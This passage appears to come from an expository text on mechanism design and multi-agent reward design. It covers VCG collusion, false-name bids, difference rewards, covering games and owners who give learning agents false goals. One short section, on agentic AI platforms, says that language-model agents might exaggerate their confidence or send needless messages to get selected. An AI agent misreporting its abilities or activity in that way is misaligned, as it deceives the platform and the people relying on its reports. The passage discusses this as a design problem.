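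This is consistent with the proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, in which only one agent's report changes. If only the owner whose cost is 2 reports 0, that owner still receives 6, but the other owner's payment rises from 7 to 9. Neither owner can raise their own payment by misreporting, but each can raise the other's without losing money. The agreement doesn't require much trust, because once both report 0, neither gains by returning to the truth, so the false reports are themselves a Nash equilibrium.

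Collusion among owners on the winning route only affects payments, but collusion among owners on the losing route can cause a more expensive route to be chosen. Suppose route B consists of two links with separate owners, and each link has a true cost of 4.5. If both owners report 0, route B wins and each owner receives 5, the cost of route A.

| Reports | Route chosen | True cost | Buyer's bill | Joint profit on A | Joint profit on B |
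|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | A | 5 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Owners on A report 0 | A | 5 | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| Owners on B report 0 | B | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

This collusion is the only case where total welfare falls, by 4, and it is also the case where the buyer pays the least. A buyer who looked only at spending would therefore welcome it.

Owners on different routes can also collude. If an owner on route B inflates their report until that route appears to cost 100, the owners on route A receive 97 and 98. The owner on route B gets nothing from the buyer and would presumably expect a share of those payments. The colluders can raise the payments without limit because together they control every route across the network.

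Colluders also face obstacles. Bachrach and colleagues show that computing the best plan for an arbitrary group is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. The group may also be unable to agree on how to share the money. In one of Bachrach and colleagues' examples, two owners on the cheapest route can make 12 by colluding, and two owners on an expensive route can make 4. All four together can make only 12, so no division gives both pairs as much as they could make separately. But Bachrach and colleagues find that a stable division exists in the simpler cases, where all the colluders are on one route and the alternative doesn't use their links.

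### One owner under several names

A single owner can achieve much the same thing with false identities. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) defines false-name bids as bids that one bidder submits under several identifiers, such as multiple e-mail addresses. In the path auction, the owner whose cost is 2 could pretend that the link is two links in a row, with different owners and a cost of 1 each. VCG would pay each supposed owner 9 − 4 = 5, for a total of 10 instead of 6. Every further invented link would add another 4.

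False names can also change who wins. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder will pay $2 billion for two radio licences together and nothing for one alone. A rival values each licence at $0.5 billion and should therefore lose. Instead, it enters under two names, each bidding $2 billion for a single licence. The two false bids total $4 billion, so VCG gives each name a licence. Neither name pays anything, because the winning bids from everyone else total $2 billion whether or not it takes part. The licences go to the bidder that values the pair at $1 billion rather than the one that values it at $2 billion.

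The same arithmetic discourages mergers. If one company bought both links on route A, VCG would pay it 9 instead of 13, so the merger would be profitable only if it reduced costs by more than 4. A merger that saved 3 would raise total welfare, but the owners would lose money on it.

According to Ausubel and Milgrom, the problems with licences arise when bidders want items only in combination. When every bidder treats the items as substitutes, losing bidders can't profit by colluding, and bidders can't profit by using false names. The links of a route are complements, because each is useless to the buyer without the others.

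### Payments that don't add up

The buyer in the path auction covers the payments to the owners, but in many settings the money has to come from the participants. Suppose an item is worth 4 to its owner and 10 to a potential buyer. VCG charges the buyer 4, the amount the buyer's valuation must exceed for the trade to go ahead, and pays the owner 10, the amount the owner's valuation must stay below. Someone else must supply the missing 6. Vickrey pointed out in 1961 that an agency running such a market would pay suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

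Public projects can have the same problem. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and is worth 8 to one resident and 7 to another. It is worth building, but under the usual VCG payments each resident pays only the part of the cost that the other's valuation doesn't cover. They pay 3 and 2, which covers only half the cost. Nisan shows that no truthful mechanism can always make the efficient choice and recover the cost of the project if residents can refuse to take part when they would lose by it.

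A different choice of *h* can raise more money, but it can't solve the problem in general. Green and Laffont proved that if agents' values are unrestricted, no efficient mechanism that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy has payments that always add up to zero. The mechanism also can't simply refund a surplus. An equal refund of road tolls was harmless because no single driver could noticeably affect the revenue. In a small auction, one agent's report can change what the others pay, so refunding that money would give the agent a new reason to misreport.

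Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism for two-sided trade can produce every worthwhile trade, leave both sides willing to take part, and work without outside money. This holds even if truth only has to be the best report on average, given what each side believes about the other. Their theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether trade is worthwhile.

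### A regulator who already knows the payoffs

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) do combine efficiency, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*. Their agents continually adjust their actions in whichever direction raises their own payoff, and a regulator adds taxes and subsidies that always sum to zero. The regulator avoids the impossibility results because the tax formulas use the agents' payoff functions directly, so nobody has to report anything.

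One of their examples has two agents, who choose the numbers *x* and *y* and have these payoffs:

- first agent: −(*x* − 4)² − *y*² + 2*xy*
- second agent: −(*y* − 4)² − 2*xy*

Left alone, the two agents settle at *x* = 4 and *y* = 0, with payoffs of 0 and −16. The sum of their payoffs is highest at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, where they receive 12 and −20. The total is 8 higher there, but the second agent loses 4 and would resist the change.

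Suppose the first agent must pay the second 4*x* + 4*y* − 16. At the new point this payment is 8, which leaves the agents with 4 and −12, so each has gained 4. Without the payment, the first agent would gain from raising *x* and the second from lowering *y*, each at a rate of 4 per unit. The payment rule exactly cancels both incentives, so the agents stay at the new point.

In general, the scheme gives every agent its old payoff plus a share of the total gain. Yan and colleagues prove that, for payoffs with suitable curvature, a regulator of three or more agents can reach the outcome that is best by its chosen measure of welfare, as long as the sum of true payoffs doesn't fall. With only two agents, an extra condition rules out some of these outcomes.

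If the regulator had to ask the agents for their payoffs, they would again have a reason to misreport them. Suppose the second agent claimed that the change cost it 8 instead of 4, and the regulator still aimed for the same point. The apparent gain would be 4, and the agent would receive half of that plus 8 in compensation, for a total of 10 instead of the 8 it would get by reporting truthfully.

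Yan and colleagues also describe an "agent priority paradox". A regulator who wants to favour one agent may give its payoff extra weight in the measure of welfare. If the weights are unequal enough, the target moves to a point where the sum of true payoffs is no higher than before. There is then no gain to share, and every agent, including the favoured one, ends up with its old payoff. The weights apply to payoffs before transfers, but the agents care about their payoffs after transfers. The favoured agent's gain before transfers therefore goes entirely to compensating the others.

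### Estimated contributions on agent platforms

Platforms that assemble teams of language-model agents face the reporting problem. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (2026) proposes adding an agent to a team only when its expected marginal contribution exceeds its cost. A self-interested agent, or the company behind it, might then exaggerate its confidence to get selected or send needless messages to look useful. VCG payments would make honesty a dominant strategy if the platform could always find the best team and calculate contributions exactly. Eslami calls it an open question whether a similar guarantee is possible with estimated contributions, and adds that VCG payments generally don't balance the budget.

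The estimates are of *Shapley values*. An agent's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the team could form. These values have the advantage of adding up to exactly what the team produces. On route A, the two owners would share the saving of 4 equally and receive 4 and 5, so the buyer would pay 9 instead of 13.

But payments of this kind can reward false reports even when they are calculated exactly. Each owner would receive half of (9 + own reported cost − the other's reported cost). The owner whose cost is 2 could report 4 and raise their payment from 4 to 5. A platform that paid by Shapley value would need a separate safeguard against false reports.

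Finding a nearly optimal team isn't enough either, because the proof that VCG rewards truthful reports requires the mechanism to choose the best outcome according to those reports. If it sometimes misses that outcome, an agent may gain from a false report that steers the mechanism to a better team. In Eslami's simulation with eight candidate agents, a simple method that adds one agent at a time achieved 99.5% of the best possible value, but this fell to as little as 66% when the estimates were noisy or when agents' skills didn't have the diminishing returns that the method assumes.

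## Rewards designed for teams of learning agents

In a path auction, the buyer can learn the owners' costs only by asking them. An engineer who programs a group of satellites or the routers in a data network has an easier task, because the machines have no payoffs until the engineer assigns them. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that the engineer therefore needs no auction or similar device to make the agents honest. The engineer measures welfare by a *global objective*, G, such as the amount of data that gets through the network, and must choose each agent's reward so that agents pursuing their rewards produce a high G.

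The agents in this work use *reinforcement learning*. Each one tries actions, receives a number after each, and gradually learns to favour the actions that brought high numbers. There is little or no central control.

### Factored and learnable rewards

If G is simply divided among the agents, so that their rewards add up to it, an agent may still gain by lowering G. Any change that raises everyone's reward also raises G, but an agent controls only its own action, which may increase its own reward while reducing the others' rewards by more. Anna and Ben's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma also added up to the total, and both players defected.

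Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, require a different property. Rewards are *factored* if, whenever one agent alone changes what it does, its reward rises exactly when G rises. An agent that raises its own reward in this way also raises G, although it may reduce other agents' rewards.

The simplest factored reward is G itself, given to every agent, but agents learn from it slowly. In a team of a hundred, G changes whenever any agent tries something new, so an agent can hardly tell whether its own choice helped. Wolpert and colleagues describe this as low *learnability*, which they measure as a reward's sensitivity to the agent's own behaviour divided by its sensitivity to everyone else's.

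Their proposal is the *wonderful-life* reward, which other researchers call a difference reward:

reward = G − G with the agent removed

The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what the world would have been like without him. The reward is factored because the agent's action doesn't affect the subtracted term, so changing the action changes the reward and G by the same amount. VCG payments rely on the same fact. The subtraction also improves learnability, because much of the other agents' effect is the same in both terms and cancels out.

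The designer removes an agent by replacing its action with a fixed null action and recalculating G with everything else unchanged. The designer doesn't have to work out how the other agents would have behaved without it, which would require a model of the whole system. However, if the agent's action affected later events, the designer must remove those effects too, or the reward is only approximately factored.

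### A bar with too many visitors

The economist Brian Arthur devised a puzzle about people who decide independently whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues simulated, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with *x* visitors contributes

*x* · *e*^(−*x*/6)

to G. The contribution is greatest at six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward from every night and adjusts it after each visit. It usually picks a night with a high estimate, and it explores less as the weeks go by.

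The researchers compared three rewards. The equal-share reward divides a night's contribution among that night's visitors. The global reward gives every agent the week's G, and the wonderful-life reward gives each agent G minus what G would be without that agent. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the average G was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the global reward and 13.05 with the wonderful-life reward. The highest possible value is about 13.2.

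With equal shares, each visitor receives *e*^(−*x*/6), which falls as the night gets busier. Agents therefore move to the quietest night until each of the seven nights has 24 visitors, which is far too many. G is then 7 × 24*e*^(−4), or about 3.1.

With the wonderful-life reward, the sixth visitor to a night earns 0.034 and the seventh earns −0.027. An agent who joins a severely overcrowded night earns almost exactly zero, because that night is already worth almost nothing. The agents settled into the best possible arrangement, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night.

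The global reward creates the same incentives, but agents can barely detect them. If 24 agents attend every night and one of them switches, G rises by only 0.006, while 167 other agents are also changing it by experimenting. Systems with the global reward eventually reached the optimum, but they needed about 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as systems with the wonderful-life reward. In a variant where only one night counted towards G, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful-life systems. Equal shares also failed in this variant, because every agent wanted the one valuable night.

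The two arrangements should be compared by G, because adding up the agents' rewards would rank them wrongly. In the even spread, the equal shares sum to G, about 3.1. In the best arrangement, the wonderful-life rewards sum to about 1.2, although G is 13.2. This comparison doesn't settle whether G is the right objective. If the agents stood for people who wanted an evening out, 36 of them would enjoy themselves in the best arrangement and 132 would not.

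### Routers that meet Braess's paradox

Many data networks send each packet along the path with the least delay for that packet, ignoring the delay it causes to others. This can cause Braess's paradox, as it can on roads. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example with six travellers and two routes. Each route has one link with a delay of 10*x* when *x* travellers use it and another with a delay of 50 + *x*. With three travellers on each route, each traveller has a total delay of 30 + 53 = 83.

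A new link, which costs 10 + *x*, then lets travellers combine the two links that cost 10*x*. The first traveller to do so lowers their own cost from 83 to 81, but raises the cost for three others by 10 each and lowers it for two others by 1 each, so the total rises by 26. Travellers who consider only their own cost keep switching until two use each of the three routes, and everyone's cost is 92. A wonderful-life reward would have fallen by 26 for the first traveller who switched, so the new link would have stayed empty.

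Wolpert and Tumer simulated networks of five to eighteen routers, comparing routers that learned from an estimated wonderful-life reward with an idealised shortest-path method that used the current load everywhere. In one network, extra links raised the shortest-path cost per packet from 165.4 to 197.7, while the learning routers' cost stayed at about 166. Across all the simulations, shortest-path costs were up to 32% higher than the learning routers' costs. The learning routers still showed the paradox under the heaviest traffic in the same network, where the extra links raised their cost from 187.4 to 191.6.

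The comparison is somewhat unfair to the shortest-path method. The routers' learning algorithm was very crude, so Wolpert and Tumer imitated a better one by letting a version with full knowledge of the network make some of the decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did worse than shortest-path routing on the network with the most routing choices, and about equally well on another. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the choice of reward than for the routing algorithm.

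### Equilibria that no single agent can improve

A factored reward always makes the best outcome an equilibrium, because an agent could gain by leaving it only if G rose above its maximum. But worse outcomes can also be equilibria, for example in a *covering problem*, where agents choose sites and G is the total value of the sites that at least one agent covers.

Suppose sites A and B are worth 1 each. Agent 1 can cover A or B, and agent 2 can cover A or an empty site worth nothing. G is highest, at 2, when agent 1 covers B and agent 2 covers A. If agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on the empty site, G is 1. Under the wonderful-life reward, also called the *marginal contribution* in the literature on covering problems, agent 1 then gets 1 and would also get 1 at B. Agent 2 gets nothing, and would get nothing at A either, because agent 1 already covers it. Neither agent gains by moving, so they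 can stay there indefinitely.

The problem doesn't depend on ties. If B is worth 0.99 and the empty site 0.01, both agents strictly prefer to stay, so G remains at 1.01 when it could be 1.99. Giving both agents G as their reward wouldn't help, since it produces the same incentives. Like the altruistic drivers stuck on the long route, the agents would have to move together.

In covering problems, an equilibrium under marginal-contribution rewards achieves at least half of the best possible G. The equilibrium may miss some sites that the best arrangement covers. Each agent could switch to the sites it covers in the best arrangement and collect the value of any that the equilibrium misses. Since it doesn't switch, its current reward must be at least that large, so the missed sites are worth no more than all the agents' rewards combined. Those rewards add up to at most the equilibrium's G, because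 an agent is rewarded only for sites that no other agent covers. The best arrangement is worth at most the equilibrium's G plus the value of the missed sites, which is at most twice the equilibrium's G.

### Rewards that depart from G

Now suppose that when two agents cover the same site, each receives half the site's value. In the example, agent 2 leaves the empty site for A, where it earns 1/2. This reward function is not factored, since agent 2 gains from a move that leaves G at 1. But the move also cuts agent 1's reward at A from 1 to 1/2, which gives agent 1 a reason to move to B, and G rises to 2.

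Rewarding duplication can also lower G. Suppose two agents can each cover either a shared site worth 1 or a private site worth 0.4. With half shares, both choose the shared site because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and G is 1. With marginal-contribution rewards, one would move to its private site, and G would be 1.4. This is the best arrangement, which half shares make unstable. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) prove in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that when agents have only local information, a designer has to give up some quality in the best equilibrium to get the strongest guarantee for the worst one.

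In *Covering Games*, Gairing (2009) considers a designer who doesn't know the sites in advance and therefore wants the reward with the best guarantee over all possible problems. If *j* agents cover a site, each receives a fraction *f*(*j*) of its value. The table below gives *f*(*j*) when there is no limit on the number of agents. Its last column compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome.

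| Reward | *f*(1) | *f*(2) | *f*(3) | *f*(4) | Guaranteed share of the best G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal share | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gairing's reward | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

A formula in Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, shows where the improvement comes from. If *f* never rises as *j* grows, the guarantee for up to *n* agents is 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the largest of these numbers:

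- *j* · *f*(*j*) − *f*(*j* + 1), for each *j* from 1 to *n* − 1
- (*n* − 1) · *f*(*n*)

Marginal contribution does badly at *j* = 1, where the number is 1 − 0 = 1, because it gives a second agent no reward. Equal shares do badly when *j* is large, because they reward crowding too much. Gairing's fractions make all the numbers equal, so no kind of problem is worse than the rest. For two agents, this gives the half share used above and a guarantee of 2/3. As the number of agents grows, the guarantee falls to 1 − 1/*e*, about 0.63. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than this for the wider class of problems with diminishing returns, even with central control.

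Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, extend the approach to objectives in which additional agents at a site may still be useful. A site of value *v* with *j* agents now contributes *v* · *w*(*j*) to G, for some function *w*. To compare an equilibrium with the best arrangement, they sort the agents at each site into *a* agents who use it only in the equilibrium, *b* who use it only in the best arrangement, and *x* who use it in both. They then look for the fractions *f* and the smallest number μ that satisfy, for every possible combination of *a*, *b* and *x*,

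*w*(*b* + *x*) − μ · *w*(*a* + *x*) + *a* · *f*(*a* + *x*) − *b* · *f*(*a* + *x* + 1) ≤ 0

The last two terms compare what agents would give up by leaving a site with what others would gain by joining it. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to its place in the best arrangement, so these terms, weighted by the sites' values, add up to at least zero across all sites. The best G is therefore at most μ times the equilibrium G. Because *f* and μ enter the conditions linearly, a computer can find the best values quickly. The guarantee is also exact, since some problem reaches this ratio. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) uses a related method to calculate tolls for road networks.

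Paccagnan and Marden tested the rewards on a problem in which vehicles choose targets and each vehicle succeeds with probability 0.8. The guaranteed fraction of the optimum was 0.556 for marginal contribution, 0.568 for equal shares and 0.688 for the optimised reward. In 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles, the worst equilibria reached 0.715 of the optimum with marginal contribution, 0.744 with equal shares and 0.802 with the optimised reward. The optimised reward also left fewer problems below any performance level up to 0.95, even though it is designed only for the worst case.

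### Agents that cannot see one another

The half share worked in the covering example because agent 1 noticed that agent 2 had joined it. If agent 1 can't see agent 2, it earns the same at A as at B and has no reason to leave. G can then stay at 1, whatever fractions the designer chooses. These two agents could belong to a team of any size. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) prove that, by this worst-case measure, a single missing link between two agents lowers the best possible guarantee for covering problems from about 0.63 to at most 1/2.

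When some agents cannot see others, marginal contribution is as good as any other reward in many networks, although it was inferior when everyone could see everyone. Singh and Brown show that it still guarantees half of the best G if at least one agent in every pair can see the other. The guarantee falls when more agents are blind. If three out of ten agents see nobody and the other seven see everyone, marginal contribution guarantees a quarter of the best G, and no reward can guarantee more.

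Covering is an extreme case, because a second agent at a site is worth nothing. Singh and Brown also calculated guarantees for objectives in which each additional agent adds less value than the last, but still some. Rewards optimised for full visibility remained close to the best available even after some agents had become blind. A designer who can't predict which links will fail may therefore lose little by using these rewards.

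If agents instead reinforce one another, lost links don't lower the guarantee. Suppose a site with *j* agents contributes *j*² times its value. Ten agents at ten separate sites worth 1 each produce 10, but they would produce 100 together at one site. An agent that moved alone to an empty site would still produce only 1, so seeing the others doesn't help it start the move to a shared site. Singh and Brown prove that no reward can guarantee more than a tenth of the optimum here, and that agents who ignore each other completely achieve that tenth. The guarantee therefore survives lost links only because it is already so low.

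In other settings, an agent's failure to observe even one other agent can do almost unlimited harm. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) describes games in which an agent can no longer observe another whose actions barely affect its reward. Every equilibrium then becomes arbitrarily bad, however sensibly the agent fills in the missing information. Its reward estimates are only slightly wrong, but a slight error can reverse its choice between two actions with nearly equal rewards, and the other agents then adapt to the wrong choice.

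### One agent that leaves the learning rule

A designer may also lose control of how an agent learns. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies players with their own payoffs, such as turbines in a wind farm that slow the wind for the turbines behind them. Each player sees only its own actions and payoffs, yet a known learning rule leads the players to the highest total welfare if they all follow it. This holds in games where every group of players can affect someone outside the group.

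Under this rule, a player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its action and very rarely experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and starts choosing actions at random. It becomes content again with probability ε^(1 − *u*), where *u* is its payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small number. The group settles only when all *N* players become content together. The probability of this is the product of their individual probabilities, ε^(*N* − total payoff), which rises with the total payoff. The players therefore end up maximising the total payoff, although none of them can observe it.

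In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets nothing. Two players who follow the rule learn to cooperate. But if a fault makes player 1 always cooperate, player 2 learns to defect, since player 1 no longer responds to defection, and their total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. If player 1 instead acts at random, player 2 never settles on an action.

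No other rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs avoids the problem in every game. Once one player's action is fixed, two games can look identical to a second player even though their best outcomes require opposite actions from the second player.

A self-interested player can exploit the rule by becoming content less readily. Suppose player 1 becomes content with probability ε^(1 − *u*) and player 2 with probability ε^((1 − *u*)/2). The group then maximises player 2's payoff plus twice player 1's. Mutual cooperation scores 1.5, but player 1 defecting while player 2 cooperates scores 1.6, so the players end up at that outcome. With a more elaborate rule, the deviating player can secure its favourite outcome in any game of this kind, as long as the others keep to the original rule.

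Shah and Marden prove that every welfare-maximising rule of this type can be exploited in some game. Player 1 can follow the rule exactly but give it false payoffs, entering 0.02 for a true payoff of 0.5, 0.9 for 0.8, and almost nothing for anything lower. The falsified total is then 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when player 1 defects alone, so the rule selects the defection. Player 1's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and player 2's falls from 0.5 to 0, which lowers the true total by 0.2.

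## Owners who give their own agents false goals

In the games that Shah and Marden studied, a player could gain by following its learning rule but entering false payoffs. Companies that leave decisions to software face the same temptation. An advertiser, for example, tells a bidding program what a click is worth, and the program then bids in thousands of auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that the advertiser is often better off entering a false value, even though the program then optimizes for the wrong goal.

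In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, software agents play the same game many times, and each tries to maximise the payoff that its user has declared. Users choose what to declare, but each is scored on their average true payoff from the agents' play. The declared payoff is therefore the agent's pursued payoff, and the principal is the one who alters it. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of declarations a *meta-game*, which is *manipulation-free* if truthful declarations are a Nash equilibrium.

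The agents learn by *regret minimisation*. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single action in every round, and the agent learns in a way that shrinks its average regret per round towards zero. The calculation holds the other agents' actions fixed, even though a different choice might have changed them.

Such agents may never settle on fixed actions, but in the duopoly and the two-action games below, their average behaviour approaches the only Nash equilibrium of the declared game, whichever regret-minimising algorithm they use.

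### Two firms that understate their costs

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838. Each firm declares a unit cost to its agent. If the declared costs are *x*₁ and *x*₂, and both firms stay in the market, the first firm's agent settles on an average output of

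(1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁) / 3

and the second firm's output follows the same formula with the costs swapped. If both firms declare 1/2, each produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each earns a profit of 1/36.

Now suppose that only the first firm lies, declaring a cost of 3/8. Its agent raises output to 1/4. If the other firm still produced 1/6, this would cut the first firm's profit to 1/48. But the other firm's agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8. The price is then 5/8, and the first firm earns 1/8 per unit, or 1/32 in total. This is more than the 1/36 it earns when both firms are truthful, and no other declaration does better against a truthful rival. An agent that knew the true cost would have produced 1/6, because that is the best response to a rival that produces 1/6.

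The second firm has the same reason to lie. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both declare 2/5, produce 1/5 and earn 1/50, or 0.02. As in a prisoner's dilemma, either firm would earn even less, about 0.018, if it alone went back to the truth.

Kolumbus and Nisan give the true profits in the first and last rows of the table below, and the liar's profit in the middle row. The other figures follow from their model by simple arithmetic. Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they paid.

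| Declared costs | Price | True profits | Profits the agents report | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.028, 0.028 | 0.028, 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.031, 0.016 | 0.063, 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.117 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.600 | 0.020, 0.020 | 0.040, 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 |

Each agent calculates profit from the cost it was given, so when both firms lie, both agents report a profit of 1/25, which is 44% more than the 1/36 they reported before. But the true profit has fallen by 28%. In the prisoner's dilemma with altruistic players, by contrast, the true payoffs also rose, though by less than the pursued payoffs.

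Whether the false goals do harm depends on whose welfare counts. The firms' joint profit falls from 1/18 to 1/25, so their shareholders would want the lying to stop. But buyers get more of the product at a lower price. Total surplus, which counts buyers as well as firms, rises from 1/9 to 3/25, close to the maximum of 1/8, so a competition authority would not want the lying to stop.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in every market of this form, total output in the meta-game equilibrium is at least as high as with truthful declarations. Both firms lose if both stay in the market, but a firm with much lower costs can gain by driving out its rival. Suppose the true costs are 0.3 and 0.6. With truthful declarations, the lower-cost firm earns about 0.111. If it declares 0.2 instead, its agent produces 0.4 and the price falls from 0.633 to 0.6, so the rival can't make a profit and produces nothing.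 The lower-cost firm then earns 0.12.

### False goals that help both users, or neither

In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users gain from lying. Call the users Carla and Dan. Carla's agent chooses Top or Bottom and Dan's agent chooses Left or Right. Carla's true payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is strictly dominant for Carla. Dan prefers Left if she plays Bottom, and Right if she plays Top. If both declare their true payoffs, their agents therefore settle on Bottom and Left, and Carla gets 2. She would get 3 from Top and Right, but an agent with her true payoffs would never stay at Top.

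Suppose Carla tells her agent that Top and Left is worth 5 to her instead of 1. No pair of fixed actions is then stable. Her agent plays Top half the time, Dan's agent plays Left a quarter of the time, and her true payoff averages 3. If she exaggerates more, her average true payoff gets close to 3.5. Dan can then gain by exaggerating too. If he declares that Top and Left is worth almost 4 to him instead of 3, and Carla exaggerates enough, the agents play Top and Right nearly all the time. Carla then gets almost 3 and Dan almost 4, and both are better off than when both told the truth.

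Carla gains because the false goal makes her agent do something she couldn't otherwise commit to. In economics, a *Stackelberg leader* is a player who commits first and lets the others respond. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user who has a dominant strategy but would do better as a Stackelberg leader gains by lying to her agent, provided she has enough freedom in what she can declare.

In some games, false goals leave the users' true payoffs unchanged in equilibrium. Suppose one user wins when the two agents' actions match and the other wins when they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, except that one of the matches is worth 2 to the first user and one of the mismatches is worth 3 to the second. If both users declare these values truthfully, they get 1/5 and 1/3. The first user can raise their payoff to 1/3 by declaring 1 instead of 2 for the special match, and the second can raise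 theirs to 2/5 by declaring 1 instead of 3 for the special mismatch. If both do so, they get 1/4 and 1/2, but each can still gain by changing their declaration again. In equilibrium they declare 3 and 1/3, and their true payoffs are back at 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that equilibrium payoffs match the truthful ones in all two-action games of this type.

The agents' reports would be badly misleading here. Using the declared payoffs, the first user's agent would report an average payoff of 1/3, and the second user's agent would report an average loss of 1/5. The second user might dismiss an agent that was in fact earning 1/3 per round.

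### Bargaining agents and company managers

The idea that owners can gain when their agents' goals differ from their own is much older than learning software. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe a buyer who merely claims a limit of $16,000. But if the seller knows that the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised only $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic can backfire if the seller has made a similar commitment to $19,000, because the seller then can't accept the offer and both sides lose a worthwhile trade.

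According to Schelling, an agent can help a principal if its instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side, or if its incentives differ from the principal's. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Economists later called this *strategic delegation*. In 1985, John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman applied it to competing firms whose managers' goals include output as well as profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), owners who care only about profit reward their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If profit has weight α and revenue has weight 1 − α, a manager treats a unit cost of *c* as though it were α*c*, because only the profit term includes costs, so choosing α is the same as declaring a false cost.

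For the duopoly above, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give α = 0.8. The managers act as if the unit cost were 2/5, the price is 3/5 and each firm earns 1/50, as in the meta-game. But Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, whereas the learning agents see only each other's past actions. The agents can respond to a rival's higher output without knowing the reason for it. A firm must still leave the false cost in place, because if its agent stopped the extra production, the rival's agent would raise its output again.

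A firm could protect itself by fixing its output. If one firm always produced 1/6, the other would earn the most by producing 1/6 too, and giving its agent a false cost would lower its own profit. Both firms would then earn more than they do with false goals. Fershtman and Judd consider contracts that fix output but doubt that owners would want them when demand is uncertain, since a manager should be able to react to market conditions. The same need for flexibility is a reason to use a learning agent.

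The incentive to lie also depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist gains nothing from lying because it has no rival to influence. In a market with many firms, each has so little influence on the others that the distortion nearly disappears. With the same demand and cost as before, Fershtman and Judd's equations imply a false cost of about 0.455 with ten firms and 0.495 with a hundred.

If firms compete by setting prices, the false goals work in the opposite direction. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each has a unit cost of 1 and sells

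34 − 2 × own price + rival's price

When managers use the true cost, each firm charges 12, sells 22 units and earns 242. A firm that raises its price gives its rival a reason to do the same, so owners now want their managers to act as if the cost were higher than it is. By Fershtman and Judd's formula, both managers act as if it were 2.5. Each firm then charges 13 and sells 21 units, and its true profit rises to 252. Profit calculated with the false cost appears to fall to 220.5.

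Buyers lose 43 in this example while the firms gain 20 between them, so total surplus falls by 23. In the quantity duopoly, false goals reduced profits and raised total surplus, but here they do the reverse. Sklivas (1987) likewise concludes in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices. To protect buyers, an authority would therefore need to know how the firms compete before judging whether their agents' false goals were a problem.

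### Preferences that survive selection

An agent can pursue a payoff that differs from its true one even if no owner chose the difference. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2004) studies large populations whose members meet at random to play a game. Each member maximises a perceived payoff, which may differ from the real one because of a disposition such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. The model treats real payoffs as fitness, so members with higher real payoffs become more common over time.

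Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game where actions vary continuously, and for almost every family of payoff distortions, some amount of distortion raises the player's real payoff. They add that this extends strategic delegation beyond the particular markets economists had studied, since almost any player can gain from a delegate with suitably different preferences.

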